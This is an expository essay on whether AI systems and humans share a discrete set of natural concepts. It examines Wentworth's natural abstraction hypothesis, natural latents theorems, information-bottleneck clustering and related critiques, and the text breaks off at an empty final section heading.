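# Whether Neural Networks and Humans Share a Discrete Set of Natural Categories

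## What does it mean for concepts to form a discrete set?

A concept is what a mind uses to treat different things as the same kind of thing, or as having the same property. Someone with the concept "tree" can look at an oak and a palm, which do not look much alike, and expect both to have roots and to stay where they are. The set of things that a concept picks out is its category, so the category for "tree" is all the trees. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied concepts in people, and the same questions now come up for artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal weights. A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, called its internal activations, much as a brain represents things with patterns of firing neurons. A network that gives oaks and palms similar representations and lamp posts different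 ones may have the concept "tree", though it may not be the same concept that a person has.

Whether neural networks and humans share categories matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. People want things that involve trees, families and injuries, and rarely think about atoms. If a network divides the world into different categories, an instruction that seems clear to a person may correspond to something else in the network. Some alignment researchers think this danger is smaller than it looks because the concepts available to any mind form an approximately discrete set, with gaps between them like the gaps between whole numbers. A person and a network that both have the concept "tree" would then mean nearly the same thing by it, since there would be no similar concept that either could have instead.

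### The natural abstraction hypothesis and claim 1b

The idea is part of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed. An abstraction summarizes part of the world by dropping most of the detail and keeping what helps with prediction. It is natural if many different kinds of mind would learn to use it. In a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth divided the hypothesis into three claims: many kinds of agent converge on roughly the same abstractions, people mostly use these same ones, and they come from the small amount of information about a thing that is still relevant far away from it. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner illustrate the third claim with a mouse fleeing a cat. Noise soon hides the effects of each hair on the cat, so tracking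 the hairs doesn't help the mouse. The cat's position and direction matter to the mouse and would matter to almost anything else in the room.

Minds could still converge on the same region of possible summaries but settle on slightly different points within it, in which case their concepts would not form a discrete set. Wentworth considered this possibility in 2021 while discussing whether a mind's values shape its concepts. He granted that an alien who watches the Earth but cares about nothing on its surface will probably have no concept of trees. But he thought that a mind either uses the tree concept or does not, and that no natural abstraction lies arbitrarily close to "tree" without being "tree". On this view, values affect which concepts a mind uses from the set but not which concepts the set contains.

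If Wentworth is right, someone who indicates "tree" closely enough has identified exactly that concept, much as rounding 6.9 to the nearest whole number gives 7. Minds may also have finer concepts, such as several kinds of snow, but each of these is also unambiguous. Wentworth made an exception for verbal definitions. Two people can write slightly different definitions of snow, but on his view a definition is only an attempt to describe the concept, and often a bad one.

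This exception deserves some suspicion. American law once gave landowners control of everything above their plots, to an indefinite height. After aeroplanes arrived, the law changed so that owners could not forbid flights. One critic thought this showed a concept changing with people's goals, while Wentworth thought people had repaired a poor definition of an unchanged concept. Wentworth may be right, but if every shift in usage counts as a repair, no shift can count against discreteness. The evidence then has to come from how people and networks sort actual cases and from what their representations look like.

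Chan and his co-authors broke the hypothesis into numbered claims, and discreteness became claim 1b: the space of abstractions that most cognitive systems use is roughly discrete. Their example is a rotating gear. One system might track its rotation speed ω, another its temperature T. A third might track only the weighted sum

aω + bT

for some real numbers a and b. Sliding a and b smoothly gives a continuous family of summaries, each of which keeps slightly different information about the gear. Claim 1b amounts to a denial that minds use this family. They use rotation speed and they use temperature, and they leave the mixtures alone.

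This is plausible for gears. Someone who wants to know how fast the next gear will turn needs ω, someone who might touch the metal needs T, and a number that blends the two serves neither of them well. The claim is less obvious as a general rule. Wind chill mixes air temperature and wind speed, though not as a plain sum, and people use it because heat loss from bare skin depends on both. Weather services have also revised the formula, so more than one member of that family has been in use. A defender of 1b can answer that heat loss from skin is a quantity in its own right, which the formulas are meant to estimate. But then whether something counts as a mixture depends on which quantities we started with.

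Chan and colleagues claim only that the set is approximately discrete. Different values and environments may make slightly different abstractions best for different systems. The set still counts as discrete if this ambiguity is "small enough that different natural abstractions don't just blend into each other".

### Three things that "discrete" can mean

The word covers at least three properties, and arguments about shared concepts often slide between them:

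- *Separate concepts*: the usable concepts are well apart, with no continuous series of variants between one and the next.
- *Sharp boundary*: every case is clearly in the category or clearly out of it.
- *Clustered instances*: the things in a domain, or their representations, fall into clumps with few cases in between.

Claim 1b requires only that concepts be separate from one another. Temperature takes a continuous range of values, and the temperatures of things do not cluster, yet "temperature" may well be a single concept with no other concept close to it. Similarly, "bald" has a vague boundary. People have anywhere from no hair to a great deal, and no one can name the hair whose loss makes a man bald, so there are many borderline cases that competent users of the word neither clearly include nor clearly exclude. "Bald" could still be one concept that everybody shares.

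A concept can also have a sharp boundary without belonging to a discrete set. Legal adulthood begins at midnight before a certain birthday, but a law could set the line at eighteen, nineteen, or eighteen and a week. Each choice gives a slightly different concept that would work about as well, so the possible concepts form a continuum. Chemical elements have sharp boundaries and also form a discrete set, since atoms have whole numbers of protons and no element lies between gold, with 79, and mercury, with 80.

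In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, asked Wentworth about whales, which people once classed as fish. Wentworth answered that words refer to clusters of similar things. There are definite answers to what the average fish is like and along which dimensions fish mainly vary, even though nobody can draw a sharp boundary around the fish. Whales sit at the edge of that cluster and also belong to the mammal cluster. If a word had no natural abstraction behind it, he said, people who used it would keep getting confused when they talked to each other.

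Clustered instances give us a reason to expect separate concepts, though they don't guarantee them. If there is a wide gap between two clusters, the boundary between the categories can move within the gap without changing the category of anything that exists. Two minds that draw it in different places will agree on every case they meet until something new turns up in the gap. If instances are spread out evenly, every movement of the boundary reclassifies something.

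### The palette and the clusters

In 2021 a reader objected to Wentworth's claim by comparing concepts to a palette of 100 colours, chosen to reproduce a 256-by-256-pixel picture of a dog with the smallest total squared error. The best palette shifts slightly if one measures error in a different colour space. It also shifts with a less thorough search algorithm, a slightly different dog, or the same dog seen from another angle. The reader reasoned that concepts also summarise rich data under tight limits, so they too should vary continuously with a mind's values, way of computing, training and senses.

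Wentworth replied that the word "slightly" is crucial. He gave a different example, in which points form six clumps arranged in two rows of three. One clustering algorithm may find all six. Another may find two clusters by looking only at height, or three by looking only at horizontal position, and a bad one may put all the points in one cluster. The details of each solution vary a little from run to run, as a cluster's centre moves or a stray point's probability of membership changes. But Wentworth would expect jumps between these solutions, not a continuous range from six clusters to one.

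Wentworth's picture has gaps in it, unlike the picture of the dog, whose fur shades from one brown to another with nothing to mark where a palette colour should go. Points spread evenly over a disc are a more extreme case. Every straight cut through the centre divides them into two clusters equally well, so the best solutions form a continuous circle. The reply shows that summaries of clumpy data come in separate kinds, but it does not show that the world is clumpy where people have concepts. It could easily be clumpy for trees but not for shades of brown.

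Even where the reply works, it turns a seemingly yes-or-no claim, "No natural abstraction lies arbitrarily close to tree", into a matter of degree. Each mind's "tree" may differ a little, but the differences must be small compared with the distance to the next concept. Suppose we can measure the distance between concepts, every mind's version of a concept lies within r of a common centre, and the centres of different concepts lie at least D apart. Two versions of the same concept then differ by at most 2r, and versions of different concepts differ by at least D − 2r. Rough pointing is safe in every case only if D is greater than 4r.

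In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024) used a small test to illustrate natural latents, a type of variable that different minds should be able to translate into one another. They ran an off-the-shelf clustering program twice, from different starting conditions, on a classic data set of about 150 irises with four measurements each. In each run, the cluster label carried about 1.57 bits of information. Once a flower's label from one run was known, 0.22 bits of uncertainty remained on average about its label from the other, which Wentworth and Lorell considered reasonable agreement.

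The paper does not compare this variation with the distance to the next concept, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Three equal clusters would carry 1.585 bits, so the program had probably found three of nearly equal size. Merging two of them gives a neighbouring, coarser way of sorting the flowers. Someone who knows only the coarse label lacks one bit about two thirds of the flowers, or 0.67 bits on average, while someone who knows the fine label can work out the coarse one. The distance between the two sortings, adding both directions, is therefore 0.67 bits. By the same measure the two runs were 0.44 bits apart, so r is at least 0.22 and 4r is at least 0.88. Since 4r is more than 0.67, even one program on one set of flowers misses the safe margin. The irises are a hard case, since two of the three species overlap, and the paper offers the model as a toy, but whether variation is "slight"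 still has to be measured.

Philosophers of language discuss an objection similar to the palette objection. *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (Grindrod, Porter and Hansen, 2024) considers it for language models, which rest on the idea that a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. The standard objection to this idea is that it makes meaning unstable, because if meanings depend on one another, any change in a speaker's system changes what the speaker means. Palettes are unstable in the same way, since moving one colour alters which pixels its neighbours should cover. Anyone who replies that the changes are small must then explain how small they are and what counts as large.

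Charlie Steiner, another alignment writer, suggested that there may be too many natural abstractions, and that they may be too similar to each other, for the idea to be useful in alignment. A reply, *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions*, treats naturalness as a matter of degree. A concept is more natural if more of the algorithms that can learn our universe efficiently favour it, and AI systems will tend to use the most natural of any group of similar concepts. This is reasonable, but it replaces the claim that "tree" has no neighbouring concepts with the claim that learners mostly don't use them. How closely learners agree then depends on how much more natural "tree" is than its neighbours. If the difference is large, they will all learn nearly the same concept, and if it is small, they will learn a range of similar ones. The reply's example is human values. According to the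 reply, the most natural concept there is probably something like a minimal summary of the values people would be happy for a powerful system to pursue, rather than those values themselves. One reader answered that this sounded like the problem Steiner had described.

### Learning a word from one example

Wentworth's main argument for a restricted set of concepts starts from how children learn words. A child who hears "apple" once or twice, with an apple in view, more or less learns the word. Wentworth and Lorell calculate how many examples the child would need if a word could mean anything. Suppose the child sees an image of one million bits. There are 2^1,000,000 such images, and a possible meaning for "apple" is any rule that sorts them into apples and non-apples, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible meanings. Each labelled example supplies at most one bit, so the child would need about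 2^1,000,000 examples to single out one rule, far more than there are atoms in the known universe. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that "there can't be that many possible semantic targets for a word".

On their account, before a child hears a new word, it has already sorted its experience into clusters without labels, and it needs only to learn which cluster the word goes with. *Interoperable High Level Structures*, a piece on adjectives, also infers that children must mostly have the categories first, since they need so few examples to learn a new word.

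Something must narrow the options, but a commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's essay pointed out that the set of possible meanings could still be immense, so long as child and adult share a prior, a set of expectations about which meanings are likely. The commenter compared this to a game in which Bob can hide anywhere in the galaxy and Alice has to find him after a very short message. If both come from Earth and Bob says "the moon", she knows which moon he means. An observer who saw a few rounds would wrongly think that there were only a few places to hide. The commenter accepted a weaker version of the conclusion, that only a small set of meanings has any significant prior probability.

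The weaker version still does not imply that concepts are separate, because a strong prior can be smooth. Suppose that "tall" could only mean "at least h centimetres in height", where h may be any number. There are infinitely many such meanings, with no gaps between them. A learner who hears some people called "tall" and others "not tall" can still estimate h quickly, because it must lie between the height of the tallest person who was "not tall" and that of the shortest who was "tall". The width of this interval is roughly inversely proportional to the number of examples. The learner ends up with a usable concept that differs from the teacher's by a centimetre or two, and neither of them may notice. Quick learning requires that the candidate meanings differ in few ways, and a smooth family with one adjustable number meets that requirement as well as a short list does.

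In reply to the same commenter, Wentworth described a toddler who hears "cow" once, points at another cow, says "cow?" and gets a nod. This is a good example of what needs explaining, but both animals are ordinary cows, so the exchange would go the same way if the toddler's concept included bison and the adult's did not. To tell separate concepts from nearly matching ones, someone has to test a case where they could differ, such as a bison.

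A shared prior could come from the world, as the natural abstraction hypothesis requires, or from the learners, since a child and a parent have the same kind of brain and much the same upbringing. *Abstractions are not Natural* takes the second view, attributing convergence to similarities between the systems that converge. Children's quick learning from adults cannot show which explanation is right. A neural network is a better test because it is built and trained differently from a human.

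### Natural kinds

Philosophers have an older term, "natural kind", for a category that corresponds to real structure in the world rather than to human convenience. Gold is the usual example, as opposed to a category like "things on my desk". Philosophers still dispute whether natural kinds exist and which categories qualify. Chan and colleagues place the natural abstraction hypothesis on the side of those who believe in natural kinds, except that cars are probably as good a natural abstraction as trees, while philosophers disagree about whether any artefact can be a natural kind.

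The psychologist James Hampton notes that many everyday concepts seem to rest on similarity alone. He distinguishes these from natural kinds, kinds that people believe have a hidden essence, and the concepts of logic and mathematics. Whether a concept is discrete probably depends on which of these types it belongs to. For example, we wouldn't expect "game" or "furniture" to have the sharp boundary that "prime number" has by definition.

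Some natural kinds, such as gold, have an essence, a property that all their members have and nothing else has. Biological species do not fit this description well, since there are albino ravens and three-legged dogs, and genes vary within every population. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed an account that does not require essences, in which a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Dogs resemble one another in build, diet, behaviour and many other ways because they share ancestors, interbreed and develop along similar lines, though any one dog may lack any one of these properties. The mechanism explains why we can safely use what we know about familiar dogs to predict what other dogs will be like. It also gives minds with different goals a reason to arrive at the same category, because whichever property a mind cares about,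 the others help predict it.

That is close to what Wentworth needs, and it does not require kinds to have sharp boundaries. The mechanism can be only partly in place, as when one species is splitting into two. Boyd held that in such cases there may be no fact about where the kind ends, and that a definition that forced an answer would describe the kind less well. He also thought that kinds are natural relative to the inferences a field of study has to make. Wentworth says something similar about his whale, which is better grouped with fish for questions about body shape and with mammals for questions about its genome.

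## Does the mathematics of natural abstraction imply separate concepts?

In 2023, claim 1b did not follow from the mathematics in Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. Chan and colleagues reviewed the results then available and found none that showed any discreteness, and Wentworth replied that he basically agreed with their list of missing results. The mathematics defined the abstraction of a system as all the information that the system carries in many places at once. One way to find this information is to resample the system. For a rotating gear, this means picking an atom at random, redrawing its motion from the range that the other atoms make likely, and repeating with other atoms for a long time. Details that only one atom carried soon vanish. The rotation speed survives because the rest of the gear constrains each redrawn atom to move with it, and the temperature survives too.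 But the definition does not divide the surviving information into separate concepts.

### Mediation, redundancy and translation

The theory now has a firmer basis. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each learn a model of the same environment. They make identical predictions about two observable parts of it, X₁ and X₂, but each explains those parts with their own hidden quantities, called latent variables or latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew his could work out hers. The answer depends on two properties.

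A latent *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know the latent's value. For example, two sets of rolls of a loaded die resemble each other only because the die has the same bias in both, so someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one set from seeing the other. A latent is *redundant* if we can work it out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, as we can tell the colour of a bicycle from any small patch of a photograph of its frame. A *natural latent* has both properties. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. We can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the molecules in two well-separated chunks are independent.

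The main theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant variable. Once we fix the value of a mediator M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so anything we compute from X₁ is independent of anything we compute from X₂. But we can compute a redundant variable R from either one, so R is independent of itself and must be constant. Each value of M therefore goes with a single value of R.

If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent is both a mediator and redundant, so each determines the other. The two latents are then the same up to relabelling, like temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. If Alice's latent is natural but Bob's is only a mediator, hers is still a function of his.

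Conversely, only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could choose X₁ itself as his latent, which mediates because nothing about X₁ remains uncertain once we know X₁. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also choose X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well, which makes it redundant.

Since real cases are rarely exact, Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The mediation error is the dependence that remains between X₁ and X₂ once we know M. The redundancy error is the entropy, or average uncertainty, that remains about R after we look at just one of the observables. If these errors are at most ε_med and ε_red, then

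H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where H(R | M) is the uncertainty about R that remains for someone who knows M. Small errors therefore give nearly perfect translation.

"Function" has a weak sense here because, as Chan and colleagues pointed out, information theory ignores how hard a calculation is. A cipher may keep all the information in a message, though nobody without the key can read it. Similarly, Alice's latent could be a function of Bob's that no one can compute. Wentworth accepted the point in 2023 and said he was working on how minds represent abstractions.

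### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example. Carol has a coin whose bias, the chance of heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is nearly redundant, because someone who sees only the second batch can usually tell which side came up more often in the first, with 0.058 bits of uncertainty remaining on average. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the median.

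This bound is loose. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero. Wentworth and Lorell leave it to the reader to show that this lowers the bound to 0.058. Under a normal approximation, the true value is about 0.04.

Nearly all the error comes from coins that are close to fair. By the normal approximation, second-batch counts from 450 to 550 heads cover a tenth of the range and account for about 97 per cent of the error. If the second batch had 700 heads, the first almost certainly had a majority of heads too. If it had 500, the first could have gone either way, a full bit of uncertainty. The uncertainty falls to about 0.7 bits at 520 heads and 0.03 at 560. Wentworth and Lorell check their total with the same reasoning. A thousand flips determine a coin's bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is in doubt only for coins with a bias within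 0.03 of one half. These make up 6 per cent of all coins and each add roughly one bit, which gives 0.06 bits overall.

"Coin that favours heads" is therefore a category with borderline cases, and when two observers disagree about a coin, it is nearly always a borderline one. The theorem does not single out this category as a separate concept, because nothing in the theorem favours a cut-off of one half. If Carol instead notes whether more than 60 per cent of the flips were heads, the redundancy error is about 0.057 bits, slightly lower than before, and the theorem applies just as well. Other cut-offs do about as well too, so there is a continuous series of coin categories, any of which two observers could share.

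None of these categories is a natural latent, because none of them mediates between the two batches. The batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median split accounts for only 0.94 of them. The bias accounts for all of them, and the uniqueness result applies to it, at least approximately. The theorem therefore supports "bias" as one shared concept but does not determine how a mind should divide it into categories.

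### When does a natural latent exist?

Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact natural latent requires a quantity that can be determined with certainty from either X₁ or X₂ alone, and X₁ and X₂ must be independent given that quantity. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, connects this requirement to older results in information theory. In 1973 Gács and Körner asked how much two people could be sure of agreeing on without communicating, if one sees X₁ and the other sees X₂. If we draw a dot for each possible value of X₁ and of X₂, and a line between any two values that can occur together, the two people can be sure of agreeing only on which connected piece of the diagram contains their values.

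Suppose X₁ is the sound an animal makes and X₂ is its appearance. If everything that barks looks like a dog and everything that meows looks like a cat, the diagram has two pieces, "dog" and "cat", and the instances form two clusters with nothing between them. Now suppose a coin toss decides the appearance of one animal in a hundred. A few animals then bark but look like cats, which joins the two pieces. The guaranteed agreement falls from 1 bit to zero, while the statistical dependence only falls from 1 bit to 0.955.

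Wyner asked the opposite question in 1975, namely how simple an exact mediator can be. For a random bit and a copy that is wrong one time in ten, the information that can be determined with certainty from either one alone is 0 bits, the mutual information is 0.531 bits, and the simplest exact mediator carries 0.873 bits. An exact natural latent exists only if all three figures are equal, and a little noise is enough to make them differ. Almost everything that people have concepts for is noisy, so claim 1b has to rely on approximate natural latents.

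A sequel, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), works out how good the approximation can be for two quantities that follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ. It measures the redundancy error as what the other observer's view would still teach you about the latent after you have seen your own. If a latent mediates exactly, this error is at least

½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits

for at least one of the two observers. Strangely, the minimum rises as the two views become more alike, approaching half a bit when they almost coincide, and drops to zero only when they are identical. Carol's coin shows why this is not a quirk of bell curves. A second batch of flips doubles the evidence about the bias, which halves the variance of the estimate, and halving a variance is worth half a bit however long the batches are.

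A latent can have a lower redundancy error if it leaves some of the dependence between the two views unexplained. At a correlation of 0.8, the views share 0.74 bits, and an exact mediator has a redundancy error of 0.42 bits for each observer. Leaving 0.05 bits unexplained reduces that error to 0.26 bits. But no latent can bring both the unexplained dependence and the redundancy error below 0.16 bits, and this minimum rises towards 0.21 bits as the correlation approaches 1.

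The best latents along this trade-off form a continuous family. A mind that wants to explain everything will choose one end, while a mind that wants to rely on its own view will choose a point further along. They all represent one underlying quantity at different levels of precision, so the variation may do little harm to communication between minds. But the approximate theory still allows close variants of the same concept, and how close they are depends on the noise.

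### Separating speed from temperature

Even if a good natural latent exists, it may contain several concepts at once. For example, every patch of a gear reveals the gear's speed ω and temperature T, and the patches have little else in common, so the pair (ω, T) is a natural latent over the patches. The pair (ω + T, ω − T) carries the same information, so it is also a natural latent. By the theorem, the two pairs are the same latent with different labels, so the theorem does not rule out the mixtures that claim 1b was supposed to exclude.

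A simplified gear can be either slow or fast and either cold or hot, with all four combinations equally likely. The natural latent has four values and carries 2 bits. We can split it into one bit for speed and one for temperature, or into one bit for temperature and one for "match", which is 1 if the gear is fast and hot or slow and cold, and 0 otherwise. Speed, temperature and match are all redundant across the patches, and each leaves exactly one bit of dependence unexplained. By the criteria of mediation and redundancy, match is therefore as good a concept as speed.

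Researchers who try to recover hidden causes from data face a similar limit. In *Provable Subspace Identification of Nonlinear Multi-view CCA*, Han, Matthes and Shen (2026) study a technique that extracts what several views of the same thing have in common. They prove that under certain conditions it finds the right shared space, but only up to a rotation, so it does not determine the individual axes within that space. They do not try to separate the original causes completely, which earlier work had shown to be an ill-posed problem.

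We can separate speed from temperature by looking at what the gear touches. The next gear in the machine turns at a related speed but may have a different temperature, so speed alone is a natural latent over those two gears. A hand that touches the metal picks up its temperature but not its speed. A mind that encounters gears in many situations would then have a reason to keep speed and temperature separate, and it would rarely encounter anything that depends on match alone. This seems a sensible explanation of why people have the concepts they do, but it relies on facts about what gears touch, which are not part of the theorem.

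Differences in correlation strength could also separate concepts. The *Introduction* to the same 2026 series describes a result for views that share several components, some more strongly correlated than others. The best approximate latent reduces every strong component to the same level of leftover correlation, called the waterline, and ignores any component already below it. Since correlations usually fade with distance, observers who are further apart should lose shared components one at a time. This bears on a question Chan and colleagues left open. A gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy, and they asked whether the levels of abstraction in between are clearly separate or change smoothly.

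The waterline result favours separate levels, with some qualifications. The number of components changes in jumps, but each component fades out gradually, because the latent carries less and less information about it as it nears the waterline. If two components are equally strong, any rotation of them does equally well, so mixtures are again as good as the components themselves. The mathematics also assumes Gaussian distributions. The series suggests testing the prediction on the representations that neural networks learn, which would be more informative than another theorem.

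### Who chooses the observables?

Everything so far takes X₁ and X₂ as given. Chan and colleagues object that a harmless change of description can make a natural latent disappear. Imagine two particles on a line that are always both to the left of some point or both to the right of it. If we describe them by their two positions, we can tell which side they are on from either position alone, so the side is redundant information. We could equally well describe them by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and physicists use both descriptions. But we can't tell the side from the distance, so in the second description the side is no longer redundant, even though the particles are the same.

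Wentworth answered that the physical world has a strongly preferred division into parts, because causes act locally. No creature senses a blend of five distant patches of space as a single reading. Mediation and redundancy do not depend on how we describe the inside of each patch. One of the co-authors was only partly persuaded, because a large group of particles can reasonably be described by its centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it, which is not a local description. A long series of local changes, each overlapping the last, can also add up to a change that involves the whole system.

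Wentworth's answer is reasonable for animals and robots, which have bodies in particular places. But it makes convergence depend partly on how minds receive their information, and Alfred Harwood challenges the hypothesis on this point in *Abstractions are not Natural*. If two systems explore the same world with the same goals, but one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white camera, the second will probably never form the concept "blue". In terms of the theorem, the two systems have different observables, so the theorem does not guarantee that their concepts will converge. Wentworth replied that minds with different senses can still converge if they are capable enough. People cannot see infrared light or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human abilities grew.

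Harwood makes a similar argument about goals. He describes a game on a grid of 36 pixels, each black or white, that starts from a random pattern. One player scores points for blackening the top half and whitening the bottom half. Another scores for a white rim around a black four-by-four square. He expects them to learn different concepts, "top half" for one and "middle square" for the other. Natural latents don't pick out either concept, because the pixels in a random pattern are independent and share no information. A scoring rule could reward any of the grid's 2^36 regions, about 69 billion. Many of these differ by a single pixel, so concepts that come from scoring rules could vary in very small steps.

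Wentworth accepts that weak or specialised agents may use only some of the natural abstractions. His hypothesis requires convergence only among agents whose situation rewards fairly general abilities, and he says it would be false if such agents with different goals failed to converge. One commenter added that two players who shared a board would each need the other's concepts to predict the other's moves.

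Alex Altair, who had discussed the matter with Harwood, suggested a compromise in which a small change in a system's goals changes its abstractions only slightly. Similar minds would still largely agree, but concepts could vary continuously with goals, which claim 1b denies. Wentworth instead told Harwood that the hypothesis's nontrivial predictions come from discreteness, and that "we don't expect to find agents e.g. using a continuum of abstractions".

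### Too many natural abstractions

Steiner worries that natural abstractions are too numerous and too alike. Counting natural latents makes this worry more definite. Robert Adragna considers a collection of N dogs. What all the dogs have in common is a natural latent, but so is what any smaller group has in common, such as the grey dogs with three legs. There are 2^N groups, which is more than a million for twenty dogs. Which of these latents should we expect an AI system to learn?

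Many of the near-copies are harmless. If we leave one dog out of a million, the summary of what dogs are like barely changes, so two people who have met different dogs can still arrive at almost the same concept. The three-legged grey dogs differ enough from dogs in general to count as a finer concept, like a particular kind of snow. Groups such as "dogs over 20 kilograms" are a bigger problem, because the limit could just as well be 21, which gives a continuous series of groups like Carol's coins.

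Besides counting the algorithms that favour a concept, *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* proposes judging its naturalness by how easily one can locate it within the most efficient representations of the universe. Natural latents suggest another ranking, by how much of the world a latent covers. "Dog" would rank above "three-legged grey dog" because it covers far more animals. Neither ranking yet includes a measurement of how far "dog" stands above similar concepts.

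Another question is when two latents count as one concept. The redness of a marker is plausibly a natural latent over the marker's parts, and the redness of a car over the car's parts, but the two sets of parts are different observables. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) addresses what makes both latents redness. It proves that a latent that is robustly natural over a mixture of several distributions is also natural over each of them. This might let one latent cover both markers and cars, though the connection to colour still needs to be worked out.

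### Small disagreements and tiny mixtures

The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, which no two real minds do. Their natural latents can differ substantially even when their predictions are nearly the same, as Wentworth showed with a counterexample in June 2024 (*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*).

A channel takes in a million random bits and outputs a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output equals the input, while Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of one in 2^50, so about 50 bits of evidence would change either one's mind. For Alice, the million-bit message is an excellent natural latent. For Bob, an empty latent is just as good, since he thinks there is no relationship to explain. Each latent has errors of about a billionth of a bit under its owner's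 beliefs, yet the two differ by a million bits.

Several commenters doubted that this was a fault. One noted that a short scientific paper can settle a dispute between two theories of the brain, and that researchers who read it may rightly change how they divide up the subject. A realistic mind might also keep "working" and "broken" as separate hypotheses, each with its own latents, instead of seeking one latent for both. Alice and Bob also hold very different beliefs about the world, despite being close by one statistical measure, and a person's experience and a language model's training data may not differ in that way. These are fair replies, but they make agreement about concepts depend on agreement about the facts, and a 50-bit disagreement is small compared with a million-bit message.

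In the same post, Wentworth also considers fixing this by building the latent from resampling each observable given the others. Alice's latent then has a tiny chance of containing noise instead of the message, and Bob's has a tiny chance of containing the message instead of noise. The two latents still differ by about a million bits, but Alice and Bob now agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the channel. In July 2024 he added a proof that a bound of this kind holds in general, but the bound gets worse as the number of variables grows, and he called it mediocre.

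The repair creates a problem for claim 1b because it relies on the latent changing gradually. As the probability that the channel works goes from 0 to 1, the resampled latent goes from pure noise to pure message. Small disagreements therefore have small effects, as translation requires, but the latents in between form a continuous series. If minds use only the two ends, that must be because the world usually provides strong evidence that the channel works or that it doesn't.

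### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's condensation is a different theory of concepts, designed to divide information into parts. *A summary of condensation* starts from the suspicion that any such division is arbitrary, since it often seems to depend on a mind's prior expectations and on how the mind works. In *Condensation* (2025), a review of the theory, Abram Demski says that its aims and methods resemble those of natural latents, and contrasts it with Claude Shannon's information theory, which deals with encoding everything at once. Condensation assumes that a mind will face particular questions, each with some probability. The goal is to store information so that the mind has to look up as little as possible to answer each one. According to *Condensation and relevance*, condensation sorts information into discrete pieces, so that a typical question needs only a few of them, whereas compression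 mixes the information together.

Suppose people ask about the simplified gear's speed half the time and its temperature the other half. If they store one bit for speed and one for temperature, every question takes one bit to answer. If they store temperature and "match" instead, a question about temperature still takes one bit, but one about speed takes two, because they have to combine the entries. The average rises from 1 bit to 1.5. By this measure, speed and temperature are better concepts than "match", although all three did equally well on mediation and redundancy.

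The advantage depends entirely on which questions people ask. If they asked about match as often as about speed and temperature, any two of the three would serve equally well as the stored pair, at an average of 4/3 bits per question. Few people would want to know about match, but people ask every winter about wind chill, which also combines speed and temperature. Condensation can therefore give minds separate concepts if their questions fall into a few separate groups. Minds with different interests will share those concepts only if they ask much the same questions.

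## How can a continuous range of experience be divided into a few categories?

Natural latents give a mind no reason to divide a continuous quantity, such as a coin's bias, into categories, but people divide such quantities all the time. They call weather cold, warm or hot, and use a handful of words for all the colours they can see. One likely reason is that memory and speech have limited capacity. Nobody can remember or report the exact shade of everything they look at, so people use a few labels instead. The best set of labels can contain a definite number of categories even when the data are smooth and have no gaps.

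### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, gave this trade-off a general form. Let X be the thing a mind encounters, C the category to which the mind assigns it, and Y whatever the mind needs to know. If X is the sound of someone speaking, for example, Y might be the words. The best way of assigning things to categories is the one that minimises

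I(X; C) − β I(C; Y).

I(X; C) is the mutual information between a thing and its category, which is roughly the number of bits about the thing that the category preserves. The goal is to keep this term small. It is zero for a mind that puts everything in one category and largest for a mind with a separate label for each thing. I(C; Y), which should be large, is the number of bits that the category provides about what matters. β sets how many bits of storage a useful bit is worth. When β is 0, everything goes into one category, and as β grows without limit, the categories become arbitrarily fine.

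A category must store at least one bit of information about X for every bit it provides about Y. This explains why, in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018), a single word for everything is optimal whenever β is 1 or less.

The best assignments are usually a matter of probability. Tishby and his co-authors prove that the chance of putting x in category c should be proportional to

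p(c) × exp(−β × D(x, c)),

where p(c) is how often the mind uses the category, and D(x, c) measures how much worse one would predict Y from the category than from x itself. If two categories do almost equally well for some x, the mind should put x sometimes in one and sometimes in the other. Their boundary is therefore soft for any finite β, and it sharpens as β grows.

To use the method, someone has to choose Y. *Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck* applies a related method to colours in photographs, aiming to identify kinds of object, such as apples or bananas, from their average colour. A mind that used colour only to identify objects could reasonably divide colours differently from one that had to describe paint.

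### How one cluster becomes two

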